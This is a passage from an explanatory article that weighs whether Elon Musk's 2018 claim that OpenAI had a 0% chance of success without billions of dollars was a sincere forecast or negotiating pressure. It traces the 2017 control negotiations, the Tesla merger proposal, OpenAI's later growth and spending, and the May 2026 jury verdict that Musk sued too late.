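Some of those investors had motives that Karpathy's analysis left out. Vinod Khosla, who co-led the capped-profit company's first funding round with Reid Hoffman, was thinking about China as well as returns. The Chinese company Baidu had opened a lab near Google's campus, and Khosla told Fortune (2026) that he "thought there needed to be another AI effort in the West".

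Tesla would not obviously have provided more money, either. By OpenAI's account, Musk's merger plan offered an immediate budget of $1 billion that would then rise exponentially. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI was also $1 billion. The later increases under Musk's plan were supposed to be funded by a self-driving system expected within two to three years, but it did not arrive in that time.

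Musk and Karpathy were wrong that only Tesla could raise the capital. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI within about five years of their emails, and Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, raised $81 billion in its stock-market debut in November 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Karpathy's word "sustainable" is harder to dismiss, because his decade runs until January 2028 and OpenAI still spends far more than it earns.

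### The case for Musk

OpenAI's own leaders agreed with Musk about roughly how much money OpenAI would need. In October 2019, three months after Microsoft's first investment, Altman said that OpenAI would probably "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised" (Vanian, 2019, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*). In October 2020, when OpenAI had GPT-3 and Microsoft's billion dollars, he still said it needed "many billions" to match DeepMind (Internal Tech Emails). Even with a motive to exaggerate, he is unlikely to have flattered DeepMind if the gap had been trivial.

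OpenAI's spending has since gone well past what Musk asked for. The Standard's *OpenAI projects US$50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* reports Brockman's testimony that the company's computing costs were about $30 million in 2017 and were expected to reach $50 billion in 2026. Musk was about four years early in saying that OpenAI needed billions per year.

The Times of India went further, calling Musk's "structural diagnosis" of January 2018 "largely correct" in an article about Mallaby's book. The verdict is the newspaper's, not Mallaby's, and it rests on events in late 2025, when Google released Gemini 3, which beat ChatGPT on benchmarks and which Google could offer to billions of existing users within days. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" of his own and told staff to improve ChatGPT. Google could pay for its AI out of search profits, while OpenAI,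 by its own projections, needed about $200 billion in revenue to turn a profit by 2030.

This is a good argument that Google had lasting advantages but a poor defence of the 0%, because Altman was trying to protect a lead that Musk had said OpenAI could never get. In late 2025, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, while Google's Gemini app had 650 million monthly users. A monthly count is more generous because it includes people who use an app only once or twice a month.

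OpenAI has since grown, though less than it hoped. By July 2026 ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users, seven months later than planned, according to PCWPlus' *A ChatGPT új felhasználói rekordja valójában az AI őrület lassulásának előjele*. OpenAI's revenue was above $20 billion in 2025, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. At the end of November 2026 its annualised revenue (a short period's sales projected over a year) was about $50 billion. That was no higher than two months before and about 20% below the company's target, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

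She linked the stall partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and reported that Google's new Neon model was taking market share. GPT-6.2 Astra is still among the strongest publicly available models, along with Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's best models. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion this year, but it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a source Forlini cited.

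OpenAI could still run out of money. Kleinman's *Why the AI industry is the real winner of the Musk-Altman trial* reports that Mallaby gave OpenAI a 50% chance of going bust before the trial verdict. Bankruptcy would support Musk's doubts about how OpenAI could pay for a long contest with Google. But his forecast would still be wrong, because it was about whether OpenAI would ever matter to Google, and Google reorganised its AI research within five months of ChatGPT's release.

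## Did he mean the 0% as a forecast, and what did the court make of it?

Musk probably believed that OpenAI would fail without far more money, since he said much the same to people he had no reason to pressure. The 0% is harder to take literally, because he kept his most extreme wording for OpenAI's leaders, whom he had tried first to control and then to move to Tesla. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and neither the jurors nor the judge ruled on whether the forecast was sound or sincere.

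### The 2017 struggle for control

By the summer of 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that OpenAI would need a for-profit company. In a message that OpenAI published, Brockman told Zilis on 13 July that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". The three men then spent six weeks negotiating over who would own and run the new company.

Zilis told Brockman on 4 September that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50 to 60% of the equity. Musk also wanted to be chief executive. According to OpenAI, he said on one call that he did not care about equity personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. On 13 September he proposed a board on which he could appoint four members and the other founders three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would "change quickly"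 as the board grew to 12 or 16 people and his influence fell to about 25%.

Musk similarly told the jury that his majority would have shrunk as the company took on shareholders, just as his stake in Tesla had fallen to around 15%. OpenAI replied that nobody had any assurance he would give up his majority on the board, Ortutay reported for the Associated Press. His own email supports OpenAI on this point. Under its terms, new members could join only if all but one of the existing members agreed, so Musk's four appointees could have preserved his majority by blocking new members.

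On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk answered that afternoon that he had had enough. He said they could either leave and do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Brockman testified that Musk had stormed out of a confrontation that year after the others refused him absolute control. "I actually thought he was going to hit me," he said, according to The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk*.

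### The case that it was pressure

Within weeks Musk proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla instead. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he said it was a happy accident that the for-profit had fallen through, because it could never have raised enough money, and then argued that the merger was OpenAI's only path. Zilis testified that Musk wanted Altman, Brockman and Sutskever to lead a new AI laboratory at Tesla, and that the options included giving Altman a seat on Tesla's board or making OpenAI a Tesla subsidiary, according to the Financial Times' *Elon Musk tried to recruit Sam Altman for role at Tesla*.

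When Musk warned OpenAI's leaders of "certain failure" in January 2018, and called Tesla the only path the next morning, he was trying to recruit them, which gave him an obvious reason to say that OpenAI was doomed.

Musk could also help make the forecast come true by taking staff and money away from OpenAI. In his February 2018 text to Zilis, he gave OpenAI little chance if he concentrated on AI at Tesla. He had already hired Karpathy away, and according to Brockman's notes from November 2017, he complained of having supplied 70% of OpenAI's cash donations. His forecast was therefore to some extent a statement of his own plans, at least while he was still deciding whether to stay.

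His reversal over the initial coin offering (ICO) fits the same pattern. By OpenAI's account, Musk congratulated the others on a successful fundraising round in mid-January 2018, agreed that they should raise $10 billion through an ICO, and told them they had solved the long-term funding problem. By 31 January he had withdrawn his support for the ICO and was predicting failure. In those two weeks the plan had lost its funding, but OpenAI had not become a worse laboratory. Musk was partly responsible for the lost funding, though OpenAI says its own leaders had also become less keen on the ICO.

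Brockman gave the jury the starkest version of what Musk said on leaving in February. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, Brockman testified that Musk saw "no hope — zero percent chance" at OpenAI and planned to start a competitor inside Tesla. He said Musk told him the work would be secret because "the shareholders wouldn't like it." Brockman was a defendant recalling a conversation from eight years earlier, and he may have taken the number from Musk's famous email that December. But his account matches what OpenAI published in 2024, before the trial.

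These retellings often omit the condition in Musk's email. Fortune (2026), summarising OpenAI's argument, has Musk saying that OpenAI's "probability of success was zero". OpenAI's own January 2026 post includes the condition, saying he gave the company no chance without billions of dollars. That wording makes the remark sound less like a threat and more like advice to raise the money.

### The case that he believed it

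In December 2016, months before the negotiations and before there was any company to fight over, Musk expressed doubts about OpenAI's prospects in a message to associates at Neuralink. He had no need to persuade any of them to give him shares or join Tesla.

Brockman's notes from November 2017 also show Musk sounding pessimistic about money. By OpenAI's account, he was not neutral, because he was asking Brockman and Sutskever at the time to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and promising not to quit for a while. When the founders told him that they would eventually need $10 billion, Musk replied that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the figure. He said he had worked hard on Bill Gates and had not even got him to visit the office. Yet he encouraged the others to try, and offered to give up his title if that helped them attract someone else. "If you can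 do it then i want to learn from you," he said, in Brockman's paraphrase. The offer suited his demand that they stay with the nonprofit, but he would have had little reason to make it if he were only trying to frighten them into joining Tesla.

The email of 26 December 2018 also does not fit a pressure campaign well. Musk had left the board ten months earlier. He did not mention Tesla, ask for shares or offer to come back, and he told OpenAI to raise billions, which would have made it a stronger competitor to any laboratory of his own. He also wrote that he hoped he was wrong. That is easy to say, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the rest of the message.

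Musk still had some influence. He had promised when he resigned to keep paying OpenAI's rent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), and Altman wanted his advice on fundraising. Musk's pride was also at stake, because he had told OpenAI's staff at a farewell meeting that only Tesla could obtain the billions required. The 0% repeated a forecast that justified his departure, so it is weaker evidence of what he believed than a new forecast would have been.

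### Telling the two apart

The best test of whether Musk meant 0% literally is to compare what he told OpenAI's leaders with what he told people who had no part in the negotiations. He should have been just as absolute with both groups if he meant it, but more hopeful in private with people outside the negotiations if he was bluffing.

| Date | Audience | Musk's view of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Associates at Neuralink | Worried it was "not on a path to catch up" |
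| January 2018 | OpenAI's leaders | "Certain failure" without dramatic action |
| February 2018 | Zilis | "Little chance" if he focused on Tesla's AI |
| February 2018 | Brockman, as he recalled it in court | "Zero percent chance" |
| November 2018 | Gabe Newell of Valve | Had lost confidence that it could find the resources |
| December 2018 | OpenAI's leaders | "0%. Not 1%" without a dramatic change |

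Musk was pessimistic about OpenAI with everyone, which is strong evidence that he wasn't bluffing. But he expressed certainty only to OpenAI's leaders. His messages with Zilis are harder to interpret because she carried messages between the two sides, so he may have expected his words to reach OpenAI. Robertson (2026), in The Verge's live coverage, summarised these messages as giving OpenAI "essentially zero chance", which is stronger than the actual wording, "little chance". Robertson also reported that Musk had asked Zilis to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI to keep information flowing. He evidently thought OpenAI was still worth watching even though it had almost no prospects, but watching it required very little of him.

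Musk's refusal of shares does not settle whether he meant the 0% as a forecast. OpenAI says it offered him equity in the capped-profit company several times and that he always declined. Someone who thought the company had no chance would see no value in its shares, but Altman was still offering them in October 2022, when Microsoft had already invested billions and the shares were plainly worth a lot. Musk must have had other reasons, perhaps a principled objection to profiting from a charity or a wish to avoid a conflict with his own companies.

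Musk could easily have meant the 0% both as a sincere forecast and as a way to press OpenAI's leaders, since people in negotiations often exaggerate things they believe. Most likely, he thought OpenAI's chances were poor, perhaps a few per cent, and rounded them down to zero because he wanted its leaders to act. If so, he added "Not 1%" for emphasis, the infinite penalty under the log score applies to a number he chose for effect, and his real belief was less absurd, though still badly wrong.

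### What each side used the emails to prove

The jury did not have to decide any of this. Musk mainly claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust (a duty to use donations for the purpose they were given for) and had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted OpenAI's for-profit structure reversed and $150 billion in damages paid to a charitable trust.

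OpenAI's lawyers used his messages to portray him as hungry for power and as an early supporter of a for-profit, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). The forecast was useful to them because Musk had written that OpenAI needed "billions per year", which he thought no donors would provide. If he knew that in 2018, he could hardly claim to be shocked by a company built to attract investors. OpenAI argued that he gave up on the project when he could not control it and sued after it had succeeded without him. One of its lawyers told the jury in his opening statement that they were there because Musk "didn't get his way", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026).

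Altman supported this account on the stand. He said Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI, control it, and have that control pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He called Musk a "critical contributor" but said he "felt he abandoned us" when the money and commitment fell away. He also said Musk "did try to kill it, I guess twice". Musk's lawyer objected, and the judge struck the remark from the record, Fortune (2026) reported.

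OpenAI used the 0% to argue both that Musk had lost hope and that he was trying to force a merger, but these readings conflict. If he had lost hope, leaving was a reasonable decision by a donor who thought his money was better spent elsewhere. Trying to force a merger would mean that he still had hope and wanted OpenAI for himself. OpenAI's lawyers did not need to choose, because under either reading he knew that OpenAI needed investors.

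Musk's lawyers relied on earlier messages. In 2015, when Altman asked for $30 million over five years, Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman promised a "pure play" nonprofit. Musk eventually gave $38 million. His lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that "the defendants in this case stole a charity," as quoted in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026), a newsletter sharply critical of Musk.

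They also had Brockman's private journal. In November 2017 he wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, and "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had taken the passage out of context. The company said Brockman and Sutskever were deciding whether to promise Musk that they would stay with the nonprofit, and they refused because they might not keep the promise. That context makes Brockman look more scrupulous, but he was still describing something close to what OpenAI did sixteen months later.

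On Musk's side of the argument, his forecast was mostly irrelevant, because a donor can expect a charity to fail and still be entitled to have his money spent as agreed. His support for a for-profit plan in 2017 that would have put him in charge also did not amount to consent to a different one in 2019. Musk testified that he had no objection to a capped for-profit that fed money into the nonprofit, but he objected to what it became.

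The harder question for Musk was when he had found out what was happening. He told the jury that he had realised it in three phases, the last beginning around 2022, according to The Ringer (2026). His lawyers tied that last phase to Microsoft's $10 billion investment. But Zilis had forwarded him the draft terms for the for-profit, and he admitted that he "did not read the fine print". Altman had written in a covering email that investors "should never expect a profit", and Musk testified that he had assumed Altman "meant what he said", as Lopatto reported.

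OpenAI had also sent him its announcement of the capped-profit company before publishing it in March 2019. His only comment was to ask OpenAI to be explicit that he had no financial interest in the company. He had made his central complaint at trial years earlier, too. He told the jury that he had given OpenAI "essentially free funding" for an $800 billion company, and in September 2017 he had written that he would be a fool if he was "essentially providing free funding" for the others to create a start-up.

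### The verdict and the appeal

The Daily Journal reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to dismiss the case as filed too late, because Musk's version of events put his claims within the time limit. She left the jurors to decide whether they believed him, and the verdict form required them to answer that question first.

On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. To win on this point, OpenAI had to show that any harm had taken place before a cut-off date, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim, according to The American Bazaar. Citing The New York Times, Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reported that the jurors found Musk had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021.

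The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding as the court's own and dismissed the claims the same day. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes her as saying, "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict." She thought there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

The jurors therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed a charity. They also did not reach OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence, which argued that Musk had forfeited his claims by trying to hire its staff for a rival. That defence would have brought them closest to judging his motives in 2018. They heard little about whether Musk had been right to fear DeepMind, because the judge had kept most argument about AI safety out of the trial.

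Both sides claimed more than the jury had found. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the jury had found that Musk's stories were "stories, not facts". That is fair for Musk's account of when he learned of the plans, but the jurors made no finding about the rest. Musk wrote that the case had turned on "a calendar technicality" and that there was "no question" Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, but the jurors made no finding about the alleged theft either.

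Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the date Musk learned of OpenAI's plans is a question of fact. Even a successful appeal would be about that date and the use of his donations, so the judges would not need to decide what he meant by 0%.
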